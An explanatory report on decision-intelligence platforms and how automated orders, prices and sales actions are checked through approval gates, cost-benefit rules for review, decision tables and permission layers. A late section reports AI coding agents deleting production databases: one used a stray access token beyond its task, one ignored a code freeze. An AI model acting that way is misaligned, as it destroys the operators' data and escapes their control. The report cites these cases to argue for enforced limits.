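# Decision-intelligence platforms and how automated business actions are checked before they take effect

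## How a recommendation becomes an automatic action, and when it can be checked

Thousands of times a week, retailers, manufacturers and distributors decide how much of a product to reorder, what to charge for it and which customers to offer a discount. Software has long supplied the forecasts behind these decisions. Many systems now also work out the decision and can enter it in the company's records, at which point a supplier starts packing or a price changes on a website. These systems are called decision-intelligence platforms. They model a recurring business decision, recommend or make it, and track the outcome. When no person makes each decision, a mistake can reach a supplier or customer unless something stops it first.

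### One order, from forecast to delivery

Suppose a chain of hardware shops sells garden hoses from one warehouse. Every night its planning software reads the stock count, open orders and recent sales, forecasts demand and sets a target stock level. Tonight the target is 500 hoses. The warehouse holds 180 and another 120 are on the way, so the software proposes ordering the remaining 200 at $25 each. Real systems are more complex, but they often still include this calculation. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordering system at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in which a neural network supplies the target and a fixed formula then subtracts the stock on hand and on order.

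An error in the input carries through the subtraction into the proposal. If a clerk types 18 hoses in stock instead of 180, the proposal becomes 362 hoses and looks as normal as the correct one.

The proposed order takes effect only through write-back, the step that enters it in the company's ERP (enterprise resource planning) system, the system of record for its orders, prices and stock levels. *Firm planned orders*, a manual page for Microsoft's Dynamics 365 software, calls this step "firming" and gives three ways to do it. A planner can tick orders in a list and firm them by hand, the software can firm them during a planning run once the order date falls within a set number of days, or a scheduled job can firm every order that matches a filter. The manual method also has a "Firm all" button, which firms every order on the list, whatever the planner has ticked. Microsoft warns that uncritical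 use of the filter can create "massive numbers of unwanted" orders, and tells users always to preview the selection first. However, a job that runs every night will also firm matching orders created after the preview.

In this software, a purchase order can have the status "Approved" without anyone having approved it. A company can switch on change management, which makes new purchase orders start as drafts and wait for sign-off. But according to Microsoft's *Approve and confirm purchase orders*, an order created by firming starts as Approved even when change management is on, except for some subcontracting orders. Firming is therefore the only approval step for the hoses, and if it runs automatically, there is no approval step. After the supplier agrees to the order, the company confirms it. The software stores an exact copy of the confirmed order and, if the company has enabled this, checks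 the order against the budget. The 362 hoses are delivered some days later.

Sometimes the software sends a setting back to the ERP system instead of an order. An article from INFORMS (2026), the operations-research society, describes software that continuously recalculates safety stocks and reorder points. Once planners accept the new values, they go back to the ERP system automatically. One acceptance then covers every order the new reorder point later triggers.

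### Why people accept a finished recommendation unread

The proposal for 200 hoses is execution-ready, meaning that it names the item, quantity, price, date and target system and can take effect without further work. A planner who gets only a forecast that hose sales will rise in May has to turn it into an order, and while doing so will look at the stock count and might notice that a count of 18 looks wrong. The finished proposal is meant to remove that work, but it also removes the accidental check. The planner can accept the proposal with one click, but rejecting it requires a reason, and finding one means opening the stock record, the forecast and the supplier's terms.

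Grouping exceptions makes the imbalance larger. In *Supply intelligence*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advertises software that clusters thousands of exceptions into a small number of strategic decisions and carries out the approved ones directly in the customer's ERP system. This may well be the only way a planning team can keep up, but each click now covers far more than one order. A better display won't necessarily solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies of an AI agent (a program, usually driven by a language model, that acts by calling other software). A clearer interface raised people's confidence but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

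### Support, augmentation and automation

Gartner, a research firm that rates business software, defines a decision-intelligence platform as a tool for building solutions that "support, augment and automate" decisions made by people or machines, using a mix of data, analytics, knowledge and AI. The definition does not require write-back, so a product that only makes suggestions can qualify. It appears at the start of Gartner's first full ranking of the market, *Magic Quadrant for Decision Intelligence Platforms* (Pidsley and Idoine, 2026), dated 26 January 2026. The ranking cites a 2024 Gartner survey in which 33 per cent of organisations had already deployed decision intelligence.

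The three verbs differ in who makes the decision. Writing for the same firm, Starita (2021) explains in *Would You Let Artificial Intelligence Make Your Pay Decisions?* that in decision support a person decides with the help of analysis, in augmentation the system recommends one or more options to a person, and in automation the system decides. The choice depends on time and complexity, according to Starita. Automation suits simple decisions due within seconds or up to 15 minutes, augmentation suits complicated ones due within minutes or hours, and support suits decisions that are complex or can wait. In SD Times' *Gartner acknowledges growth of decision intelligence platforms with inaugural Magic Quadrant*, the Gartner analyst Kjell Carlsson reserves full automation for lower-risk, highly standardised processes such as small credit decisions, and S&P Global (2026) observes that decisions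 safe to automate are typically reversible. These are market analysts' rules of thumb, and none comes with a measured error rate.

Three categories are too few to show whether a check comes before the action. Pidsley and Idoine describe their 17 vendors in more specific terms, which fall into the following groups.

| Arrangement | What happens | Vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The software suggests and a person chooses | Oracle, Quantexa |
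| Approved augmentation | The action waits for a person's explicit approval | CRIF, Faculty, RelationalAI |
| Reversible augmentation | The software acts unless a person rejects the decision afterwards | Rulex, SAS |
| Audited automation | The software acts and people routinely review later | Aera, Decisions, FlexRule, IBM |
| Autonomous automation | The software acts, with human review only when needed | ACTICO, FICO, InRule, o9, Pegasystems, Sapiens |

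In 12 of the 17 products, the action happens before any routine human review. Two of those 12 are classed as augmentation, which in Starita's usage means that a person still decides, so a product's label does not reliably show whether a person reviews an action first. The table does not fully show this either, because it describes what vendors offer, and a customer may well set up the same product more cautiously.

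### Before release, before each action, and afterwards

A company can check an automated decision at three points. It can test the whole system before release, check each proposed action before it takes effect, and monitor the result afterward, undoing what it can.

The cheapest test before release is a backtest, which replays past data under the new ordering policy and calculates what the stock would have been. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) explains that the replay keeps the inputs that the policy does not influence, such as customer demand, unchanged. Backtests are harder when the past record depends on past decisions. If the old policy let the hoses run out in June, the record shows no sales in late June even if customers still wanted them. Alibaba, for example, has to estimate the missing demand from the time at which stock ran out. Prices are harder still, because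 no record shows how customers would have reacted to a price that nobody charged. A simulation fills such gaps with a model of how customers and suppliers respond, so its accuracy depends on that model. Companies most want to test policies that depart from historical patterns, but *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* cautions that a model trained on history alone may fail for such policies.

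Shadow mode comes closer to real conditions. The new system runs on live data, and the company records its decisions without carrying them out. This works well for finding broken data feeds, wrong units and absurd quantities, but it cannot show the consequences of the system's decisions. If the system would have ordered 300 hoses and the planner ordered 200, the stock on the shelf results from the planner's order. To see the consequences, the company needs a limited trial in which the system controls a small share of products or customers.

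*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers software that learns a policy by trial and error. It finds that production systems use shadow tests, trials on small shares of live traffic, monitoring and scheduled retraining, but that many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulator or backtest results. Alibaba's inventory system is one of the better documented exceptions, though the results are the company's own, written up jointly with university researchers. In one of its routine offline tests, the company trained the system on product histories from July to September 2024 and tested it on later ones, from February to April 2025.

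The live trial began in July 2024 on 10 per cent of imported products, which Alibaba hand-picked because they had obvious problems. Measured against the change in the other 90 per cent, the average time a unit sat in stock fell by 9.53 days, and the share of days that ended with empty shelves also fell. In April 2025 Alibaba extended the system to all imported and 87 per cent of domestic products. This left no untouched group for comparison, so the company simulated what the old system would have done with that month's actual delivery times. By this measure, the gain on imported products was 1 day. Xie and colleagues disclose the hand-picking, and the gap between 9.53 days and 1 day is a warning that a trial on the worst cases reveals little about the average case. Alibaba continued monitoring through the summer, when it retrained the system, and by October 2025 the software controlled all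 of the more than one million combinations of product and warehouse.

Tests before release can't cover everything, especially for AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a system designed to be flexible could take. Even a stock system that has passed every test will still act on a wrong entry, ordering 362 hoses if somebody types 18 by mistake.

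This is why platforms check each action before it takes effect. A hard limit is a fixed rule in code that the recommending model cannot change, such as a $10,000 cap on any one hose order. That cap would block an order for 3,620 hoses but allow the order for 362, which comes to $9,050. An approval gate holds an order until an authorised person accepts or rejects it, and could catch the smaller order if that person checks the stock count.

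After an action takes effect, the remaining checks are monitoring and rollback, and less can be rolled back as time passes. In Microsoft's software, a company can cancel only the part of an order that it has not yet received or been billed for. If it ordered 5 units and 3 have arrived, it can cancel 2. Under change management, the cancellation itself must go through the approval workflow. The rules appear to mean that an automatically firmed order can be created without approval but needs approval to be cancelled. A shop can restore an old price in seconds, but the sales it already made at the wrong price stand.

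### When a human review pays

Approval gates cost money, and reviewers sometimes reject or worsen sound recommendations. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong and L the loss if it is. Each review costs c, and reviewers catch a share d of the errors. They also spoil a share f of the sound recommendations, at a cost of G each. A gate is worth having when the expected loss it prevents, pdL, is greater than its expected cost, c + (1 − p)fG.

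Without review, the expected loss per recommendation is p·L. With review, the company pays c every time, still loses L on the errors that slip past, and loses G on the sound recommendations that the reviewer spoils:

c + p·(1−d)·L + (1−p)·f·G

Review pays when this sum is smaller than p·L. Subtracting the missed errors from both sides leaves

**p·d·L > c + (1−p)·f·G**

On the left is the loss that the reviewer prevents, on the right what the reviewer costs.

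With invented figures of p = 2%, d = 60%, c = $8, f = 5% and G = $400, the right-hand side is $8 + 0.98 × 0.05 × $400 = $27.60. If a wrong order costs $5,000, the left-hand side is 0.02 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $60, so review saves money. If a wrong order costs $1,000, the left-hand side is $12, so review loses money. Review breaks even when a wrong order costs $2,300.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 orders are wrong, and the reviewer catches 12 of them but spoils 49 of the 980 sound orders. The reviewer makes about four times as many bad changes as good ones, but is still worth having if a wrong order loses $5,000, because each error caught saves far more than a spoiled order costs. Spoiled orders account for most of the $27.60. If the reviewer spoiled none (f = 0), the break-even loss would drop from $2,300 to about $670.

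Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The rule compares the cost of a review plus the loss that remains after it with the expected loss without one. It has no separate term for spoiled work, but Lonkar does want companies to count how often reviewers needlessly change correct output. A company would use that count to estimate f. To estimate d, a company can slip known errors into the approval queue and see how many the reviewers catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends.

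A small error rate p is harder to estimate. If 300 orders in a row contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, with a loss of $5,000 per error, each review costs $27.80 and prevents an average of $30 of loss. So 300 orders without an error would not be enough to justify removing the gate.

The value of p can also vary between orders. Suppose a warning sign, such as a stock count that fell by 90 per cent overnight, flags a tenth of the orders, and these contain half the errors. Among the flagged orders p is 10 per cent, and review is worthwhile even if an error loses only $1,000 ($60 against $26). How well a system's errors can be flagged may matter more than its average accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the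 same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent.

The rule does not account for delay. An order that waits over a weekend for a signature may miss the supplier's cut-off, and the wait depends on how many other orders are in the queue. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, say automation is attractive because it can cut the time between detecting a problem and acting on it from days to minutes (Metzger works for SAP, which sells ERP software). Hurrying the reviewers is a poor answer because d is not constant. As *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) points out, review gets worse when requests come too often or under time pressure.

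The rule also assumes that errors come one at a time. An average error rate of 2 per cent could mean twenty scattered mistakes in every thousand orders, or a system that is right for 49 days and wrong about every order on the fiftieth because a supplier has started to count in boxes instead of single items. A warehouse can absorb twenty surplus deliveries but not a thousand, so L grows when errors arrive together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a case in which errors in unreviewed actions spread to later unreviewed actions. Some review can then be worthwhile even when a single unreviewed action does less harm than a review costs. When that harm is about a third of the review cost, the best policy in the model is still to review about a fifth of all actions.

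Finally, L and G cover only the company's own losses. An overcharge caused by a pricing error counts toward L only if the company has to refund the money or loses the customer. The same applies to other firms' losses. Gieger and Metzger warn that companies with similar data and optimisation logic could all turn to the same suppliers at once and amplify the demand on them. Each company's orders could pass its own review and still contribute to a shortage for everyone who buys from those suppliers.

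## How Aera and Microsoft turn recommendations into actions

Gartner's ranking lists Aera Technology, a US company that sells software for supply decisions, among four vendors under audited automation, where the software acts and people routinely review later. According to Aera's own documents, however, some decisions wait for a planner and others go straight through, depending on the customer's settings.

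### From expiring soup to a transfer order

Aera's software consists of "skills", each built for one business problem. A skill has four parts, according to Aera Technology's *Aera Skills™*. Data crawlers collect records from the customer's systems into a shared store, the Decision Data Model. Analytics process those records using machine learning, simulation or plain calculation. Decision logic, made up of workflows and business rules, turns the results into a decision and prompts a person for input where necessary. The last part, write-back, pushes the decision into the target system.

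One such skill deals with aging stock. According to Aera Technology's *Addressing Aging Inventory Management with AI*, the software combines each batch's stock records with projected demand and bills of materials (the lists of what goes into each product). It picks out the most critical exceptions and compares the cost and risk of moving the stock, changing purchase or production orders, selling the stock off, or writing it off.

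In an invented example of that comparison, a food company has 2,000 cartons of soup in its northern warehouse, all expiring in 60 days. It expects to sell 1,200 there and have 800 left over. A carton sells for $14. A discount dealer would pay $3 a carton, shipping one to the southern warehouse costs $2, and disposing of one costs $1. According to the forecast, the south could sell 600 extra cartons before they expire.

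| Option for the 800 cartons | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write off | 800 × −$1 | −$800 |
| Sell to the dealer | 800 × $3 | $2,400 |
| Transfer to the south | 600 × $14 − 800 × $2 − 200 × $1 | $6,600 |

The transfer is by far the best option if the southern forecast is right, but the dealer's offer is better if the south sells fewer than 320 of the cartons. If it sells only 100, the transfer loses $900, which is worse than throwing everything away. A planner who sees "$6,600" next to an accept button has good reason to ask how reliable the forecast of 600 cartons is.

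Aera Technology's *Dynamic Engagement* describes an inbox where planners receive recommendations, which can be sorted by urgency or financial impact. The inbox shows each recommendation's projected effect on revenue, cost and units, and links to the detailed analysis. The planner accepts, modifies or rejects the recommendation, and Aera Technology says the software can then write the change into the system of record. Some actions may start without this step. Aera Technology says its skill for ageing stock automatically triggers actions including disposal workflows, markdown approvals and stock reallocation. A price cut therefore seems to need someone's approval, but a reallocation may not.

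Aera's software learns from the planner's response to each recommendation and from the eventual outcome. The inbox stores whether the planner accepted, modified or rejected the recommendation, and the skills use this record to learn and to find more decisions to automate. But if planners accept 98 of 100 recommendations, the recommendations may be very good, or the planners may have stopped reading them. A company that removes the approval step because of a high acceptance rate could therefore be relying on approvals that planners gave without thinking.

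Outcomes are better evidence, but they exist only for the option the company chose. If the planner sells the soup to the dealer, nobody learns how many cartons would have sold in the south, and the next recommendation depends on that number.

### Reasoning in conversation, policies in writing

An ordinary skill handles a problem that somebody has modelled in advance. In May 2026 Aera added what it calls agentic reasoning to handle problems that haven't been modelled. A user describes a situation in plain words. According to Aera Technology's *Introducing Agentic Reasoning for Enterprise Decisions-Making*, the system then finds the relevant data, tools and earlier decisions, compares scenarios and returns options with recommended actions. It carries out the action or routes it to the right person, depending on the governance settings and approval requirements. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Aera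 adds agentic reasoning for enterprise decisions* that all of this can happen within a single conversation.

Language models reason about exceptions and novel questions, while rule-based skills continue to handle repetitive, high-volume decisions. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves the less predictable software to handle the cases where past data help least. To save money, the system passes only the relevant part of the company's data to the reasoning step. Suppose a quality inspector has put the soup on hold and the search does not retrieve the hold. The language model would then reasonably recommend the transfer, based on the data it received. A useful pre-execution check has to look up the hold in the system of record, because a check against only the data the model received would miss it too.

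On 27 October 2026 Aera Technology announced six more features. The most important one for checking actions is Policy Studio. *Aera unveils six tools to automate enterprise decisions* (Sugue, 2026) describes how it works. A user uploads a policy document or describes a rule in plain language. The software drafts formal rules, a person approves them, and the company can try them on live decisions before enforcing them. An active rule can block a decision, request approval or issue a warning. According to Aera Technology's *Aera Expands the Frontier of Enterprise Decision Intelligence*, the software checks rules such as approval thresholds, payment terms and regional variations before a decision takes effect.

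Drafting the formal rules is probably the hard part. For example, a purchasing manual might contain the sentence "Orders above $10,000 need a manager's approval". The obvious formal rule tests each order separately, so four orders of 362 garden hoses, at $9,050 per order, would all pass, although they total $36,200. Whoever approves the draft rule has to notice that the manual was probably meant to cover this case too.

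A trial on live decisions may not reveal that a new rule is too lax. Aera Technology explains that during the trial, the software records potential violations of the rule and their impact. If the rule is too strict, somebody will complain about the long list of violations, but a lax rule produces a short list, which looks like good compliance. To find out what the rule misses, the company would have to run it on orders that it already knows to be bad.

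A warning may prompt a planner to take a second look at an order in their inbox, but if the order executes automatically, the warning is only logged and does not stop it. Exceptions seem better designed because each one is recorded and expires after a set time. A buyer's permission to exceed the spending cap during a flood, for example, will not stay in place for years if everyone forgets about it.

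The other five features make automation easier to build, connect or watch:

- **Skill Building** turns a plain-language request into an automated decision. The user reviews a plan, refines it and approves it, all in one working session.
- **Dynamic UX** lets employees design their own screens for recommendations and actions.
- **Interoperability functions** connect Aera to Microsoft's Copilot Studio, to outside agents and to outside tools.
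- **Command Centre** displays decision activity and its business impact across the company.
- **Decision Ledger** stores the audit records, including the results of policy checks.

Skill Building reduces the time it takes to build a skill, including its write-back, but not the time it takes to test it. A company that builds a skill in an afternoon still needs to backtest it and run it in shadow mode for weeks.

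Decision Ledger can store decisions that another platform passes to it, but storing a decision doesn't check it. Aera's policies can't block an order that an outside agent places first and reports afterwards. They can block it only if the agent's permissions in the ordering system require it to get approval before ordering.

### What customers report

Kerry Group, an Irish food-ingredients company, is a named customer of Aera. Gartner's *Fast ROI with Agentic Decision Intelligence* (2026), the listing for an Aera conference session, announces a talk by Kerry's supply-chain chief, Jamie Dunn. According to the listing, the software has automated thousands of decisions, saved significant time, cut waste and reduced supply-chain risk "by millions of dollars". These are claims by a vendor and its customer, and they are hard to interpret. A reduction in risk is an estimate of losses that did not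 happen, so its size depends on what the company assumes would have happened without the software.

J.D. Irving, a Canadian conglomerate, also uses Aera Technology's software. Aera quotes its vice president, Georges Tetegan, as crediting the software with predicting problems and providing recommendations in real time. Aera itself claims a 20 per cent improvement in inventory performance. "Inventory performance" could mean the value of the stock, the time it sits in the warehouse or how often shelves are empty, and a company can easily improve one of these at the expense of another.

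The more precise figures come from companies Aera does not name. Aera Technology's *Improving Inventory Performance in Food and Beverage Supply Chains Using Decision Intelligence* reports that one company saved $20 million and improved its forecast accuracy by 4 to 13 per cent. Aera attributes the saving to acting on decisions the company had previously left "unactioned". The saving is therefore measured against doing nothing, and two more planners or a simple fixed rule might have achieved part of it.

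Aera Technology reports that when a consumer-goods company automated its claims handling, the software covered more than 90 per cent of claims, cut manual effort by more than 80 per cent and was more than 85 per cent accurate. This is the only one of these results with anything like an error rate. If the software covers 900 of 1,000 claims and gets 85 per cent of them right, it gets 135 wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the claims and on how many of the 135 errors a person catches before payment.

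None of these figures separates the software's effect from everything else that changed at the same time. A controlled comparison would randomly assign some warehouses to the software and leave the others on the old method over the same months. Random assignment matters because companies tend to start where things are worst, as Alibaba did with its hand-picked products, and the worst warehouses often improve anyway.

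Warehouses that exchange stock would have to be in the same group. Otherwise the software could appear to reduce losses by shipping expiring soup to a warehouse in the comparison group, which would then record the loss. The company would also have to choose its measures in advance and count everything, including freight, shortages and the planners' time. A third group of warehouses using a simple rule would show whether the more complicated software is worth its price. To test the checks, the company would also have to vary them, for example by sending a random half of the recommendations through approval and letting the rest execute without it.

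### Microsoft's four sales accounts

Microsoft's example concerns sales instead of stock, and it shows more of how the system works. In October 2026, Microsoft (2026) published a demonstration of software that suggests a sales representative's next action. The demonstration shows the models' real responses to four fictional accounts.

| Account | Value | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Apex | $76,000 | None: the buyer wants a demonstration of a feature that exists |
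| Summit | $210,000 | The buyer wants features that may not all be available |
| Coastal | $158,000 | The customer has paused sales contact until 23 October |
| Permit applicant | $3.1 million | The name only resembles a customer's, and the sum is a construction budget |

The application's code enforces contact restrictions, evidence requirements and identity checks before it accepts any model's recommendation. These checks are needed because sorting by value would put the permit applicant first, although nobody knows who the applicant is or whether the project needs software. The unverified applicant goes to a person for review, and Coastal is excluded until 23 October regardless of its size.

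Counting the pause as one factor among many would be a bad idea, because a large enough dollar amount could outweigh it. A formula might, for example, award one point per $1,000 and deduct 50 points if the customer has asked for no contact. Coastal would then score 108 and Apex 76, so the representative would call Coastal even though it had asked to be left alone. A larger deduction would only raise the dollar amount needed to outweigh the request, whereas a hard limit would block the call whatever the amount.

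Code can enforce the pause only if someone has entered it in a field the code reads. If Coastal's request appears only in an email ("please leave us alone until the 23rd"), a model would have to find it there, and the limit would be no more reliable than the model's reading.

For the remaining judgement, Microsoft compared a fixed scoring formula with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model from 2024, and Microsoft-Decision-1, a model Microsoft had released earlier that month. The formula used the deal's value, the territory's shortfall against its sales quota, whether the buyer had requested a meeting and whether the buyer needed an unavailable feature. In the routine scenario, all three methods produced the same ranking and next actions. Microsoft concluded that the formula was the simplest adequate solution.

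Microsoft then changed the evidence so that Apex has the larger estimated value, but its meeting is exploratory, with no approved budget or established buying process. Summit has a smaller pilot project with funding, a completed requirements review and a rollout that could start soon. Both have requested a meeting, and neither needs a missing feature. The formula treats both meeting requests alike and ranks Apex first, while both models rank Summit first.

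This result is limited evidence for the models, because Microsoft wrote the case with "Summit first" as the intended answer, and it states that the result does not prove better revenue. The formula might well rank Summit first too if a programmer added fields for approved budget and readiness, but somebody would then have to fill in those fields for every account, which is the work that the models save. The models also did not always agree. In one earlier run, GPT-4o suggested contacting Apex, while Decision-1 suggested researching it further, so Apex would get a sales call under one recommendation but not the other.

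### A number in place of a reason

Decision-1 is a decision model, which chooses among answers instead of writing text. The software sends it a situation, a question and the permitted answers. Microsoft's *Announcing Decision APIs as actions in Azure Logic Apps* (2026) describes three types of question. A yes/no question returns a probability between 0 and 1. A choice returns one option from a fixed list, with a probability for each option. A score returns a position on an ordered scale. In the sales demonstration, the application asked for a choice of action and a priority score for each eligible account. Microsoft's *Use the Azure OpenAI Decisions API* (2026) describes a similar service that runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

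The fixed list is a safeguard because a model that can choose only among "contact", "clarify", "defer" and "review" cannot propose a 40 per cent discount. It can still choose wrongly, and it will choose an option even when the evidence is too weak to support one. Nopanen (2026), in *Microsoft-Decision-1 available in Microsoft Foundry*, a consultant's first look at the model, recommends adding an option such as "cannot tell".

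A score can hide uncertainty because it is an average weighted by probability. If 1 means low priority, 2 medium and 3 high, an account with a 100 per cent probability of being medium scores 2, and so does an account with a 50 per cent probability each of being low or high. The first account needs no special attention, but a person should look at the second. The service also returns these probabilities, so the reviewer's screen should show them.

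The reviewer gets no explanation. Nopanen writes, "You get a number, not a reason". A representative who doubts "contact Summit, 0.83" must go back to the account's documents to find out what the score might be based on. GPT-4o can write an explanation, but a language model's explanation can be convincing and still have little to do with its answer. It may be better to ask Decision-1 several narrow questions in one request, such as whether the customer has an approved budget and whether the requirements review is complete, because a person can check each answer against a document in a minute.

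The number is still useful for deciding which actions need a person at all, provided that it is calibrated. Calibration means that of all the answers to which the model gives a probability of 90 per cent, about 90 per cent are right. The chance of an error, p in the earlier rule for when a review pays, is then one minus that probability, and the company can calculate p for each order separately. Solving the rule for p gives

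**p > (c + f·G) / (d·L + f·G)**

Using the same invented figures as before, a review costs $8, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors but spoil 5 per cent of sound orders, at $400 each. If an error would lose $5,000, a review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above $28 / $3,020, or about 0.9 per cent. The software should therefore act alone only when the model's confidence exceeds 99.1 per cent. For a $1,000 loss, 95.5 per cent is enough.

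That makes the accuracy of the highest probabilities especially important. A company would need to check about a thousand answers marked 99 per cent by hand to tell whether one or two in a hundred are wrong. *Microsoft's new model helps AI agents judge their next move* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft tested the model on 36 benchmarks with nearly 150,000 questions, but that it also advises developers to validate the model and their thresholds on examples from their own use. Nopanen gives a practical reason to follow this advice. Microsoft did not evaluate the model in Finnish or Swedish, so its probabilities may be off for Nordic customers.

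A successor, Decision-1.1, followed on 18 November. It averaged 78.8 per cent accuracy in Microsoft's own tests on 102 benchmarks (Microsoft, 2026). The benchmarks cover many kinds of question, so the average does not predict the model's accuracy on hose orders, but a model that got about one in five benchmark answers wrong needs good thresholds.

Price is no obstacle to checking orders automatically. At $0.042 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), checking a million orders described in 2,000 tokens each would cost $84. Human review at $8 per order would cost $8 million. However, the automated check, like the ordering software, cannot detect a mistyped stock count if that is the only count it receives.

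### Decision tables

A company that can write down the conditions for a decision can put them in a decision table, where each row lists conditions and the result. DMN (Decision Model and Notation), a standard published by the Object Management Group, an industry consortium, defines how these tables look and how software must read them, so a manager can read the same table that the software executes. The table below gives the largest discount that a sales representative may offer to a customer who installs software at several sites.

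| Row | Sites ordered | Overdue invoices | Largest discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any number | Yes | 0% |
| 2 | 1 to 9 | No | 5% |
| 3 | 10 to 49 | No | 10% |
| 4 | 50 or more | No | 15% |

An order for 12 sites from a customer with no overdue invoices matches row 3, so the limit is 10 per cent. Representatives can look at the row to see why that limit applies, and managers can change the row if they disagree.

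Every DMN table has a "hit policy", which determines what happens when several rows match. The default, "unique", allows only one match. If somebody changes row 3 to "10 to 50", an order for exactly 50 sites matches both row 3 and row 4, which under the unique policy is an error that the company has to fix. Under the "first" policy, the software would use row 3 and limit the discount to 10 per cent, and the mistake might go unnoticed for years.

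The opposite problem is a gap, where no row matches. If the invoice system is down and the value for "overdue invoices" is missing, none of rows 1 to 4 matches, and a DMN table without a default returns an empty result. The software around the table has to block the offer in that case (fail closed), because treating a missing limit as "no limit" would make matters worse.

A program can check the table for overlaps and gaps before anyone uses it. The three size bands and two invoice states make six combinations, and the four rows cover each of them exactly once. Nobody can check a language model or a decision model this way, because the possible inputs are endless. But the table can't read an email, so companies can use a model to extract the facts and a table to apply the policy. DecisionRules' *Microsoft Foundry*, a vendor's product page, describes AI models that interpret unstructured inputs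 and return typed values, which then continue through a workflow of decision tables and other rules. The discount limit stays fixed, but if the model misreads the email, the workflow can still apply the wrong row.

### Why an edited recommendation needs a new check

After the choice of account, Microsoft's demonstration moves to the harder question of whether the seller can propose a rollout that fits the customer's deadline and budget. The parts of such a proposal depend on one another, and the representative will probably want to change some of them.

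In an example with invented numbers, Summit has $80,000 and wants to finish within eight weeks. Each site costs $6,000, and the installation crew completes two sites a week. The software proposes 12 sites, which would cost $72,000 and take six weeks, and the proposal passes every check.

Then the customer asks for three more sites, and the representative changes 12 to 15. The work now takes seven and a half weeks, still within the deadline, but the price rises to $90,000, which is over budget. The representative adds a 15 per cent discount, bringing the price down to $76,500. The proposal now meets the customer's deadline and budget, but the discount exceeds the seller's 10 per cent limit in row 3.

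Each change was a reasonable response to the one before, but the software still has to test the whole proposal against all the constraints after every edit. If it checked only the original, the edited proposal would go out with an unauthorised discount and a record showing that the original had passed. Checking only the changed field would miss the broken budget, because adding sites raised the total cost without exceeding any limit on the number of sites.

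When a proposal fails the new test, it is safer for the software to return it to the representative and show which constraint failed than to cut the discount to the permitted 10 per cent automatically. That cut would raise the price to $81,000, $1,000 over Summit's budget. Fourteen sites at 10 per cent off would cost $75,600, take seven weeks and pass the test, but only the representative can find out whether the customer would accept 14.

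The same problem arises wherever a person can modify a recommendation, including in Aera's inbox. If the policy check runs before the planner opens the recommendation, any changes the planner makes go unchecked. The final check has to run after the last edit, immediately before write-back. An edit should also cancel any earlier approval. If a manager approved 12 sites at full price and the planner changes this to 15 at a discount, the manager should have to approve the new version.

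A proposed action can become invalid while it waits to run, even if nobody edits it. A customer may ask for a pause in contact while an email is in the queue, or another order may take the stock needed for a transfer. The final check therefore needs current data, not the data the software used to make the recommendation.

Sometimes the representative is right to propose a discount above the limit for a particular customer. An authorized director can then grant an exception for that one proposal. The software should still test the other constraints, including the deadline, because the exception applies only to the discount limit.

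## Permissions, limits and approval before each action

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-rental firms manage their bookings. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model) was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details did not match. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live data, which took nine seconds.

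Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, which hosted the database, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the account. Crane had made it only to manage web domains. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. When users deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the company kept it for 48 hours in case they changed their minds. The API, the interface for programs, deleted volumes at once without asking for confirmation. Eleven days earlier, a Railway employee had explained this difference to another customer who had lost a volume, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026).

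The volume's own backups also seemed to be gone, so PocketOS first used a three-month-old copy. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026). Railway eventually recovered all the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that this took 30 minutes once the two chief executives were in contact. A few days later, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for deletions through the API.

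Cursor already had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". An earlier case supports this: in July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a user's database during a declared freeze on changes, despite an instruction to wait for human approval (Fortune, 2025). By contrast, a token limited to web domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion regardless of what the model did.

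### One price cut through six layers

*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a system with six layers between an AI agent's request and its effect. The system runs in commercial software for managing work orders and covers 85 tools, which are the functions an agent can call. The paper has no pricing example, but the same layers could handle a price change. Suppose the hardware chain pays $25 for each hose and sells it for $40, and an agent working for the manager of the Riverside store proposes cutting the price there by 30 per cent, to $28.

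The first layer checks that the request has the required fields, with values of the right type and within the tool's limits. A discount of 300 per cent would fail, and the agent would get an error message explaining what to correct. This layer does not catch values that are valid but wrong, such as a discount of 30 per cent when the manager wanted 3.

Next, the software checks whether the agent's role may use the price tool by looking it up in a grid that has a yes or no for each pair of role and tool. The third layer checks which objects the agent may act on. Permissions can cover a whole company, one brand, one store or one user, so the Riverside manager's agent may change prices only at Riverside. At PocketOS, a token restricted to the test environment would have failed this check when the agent tried to delete a live volume.

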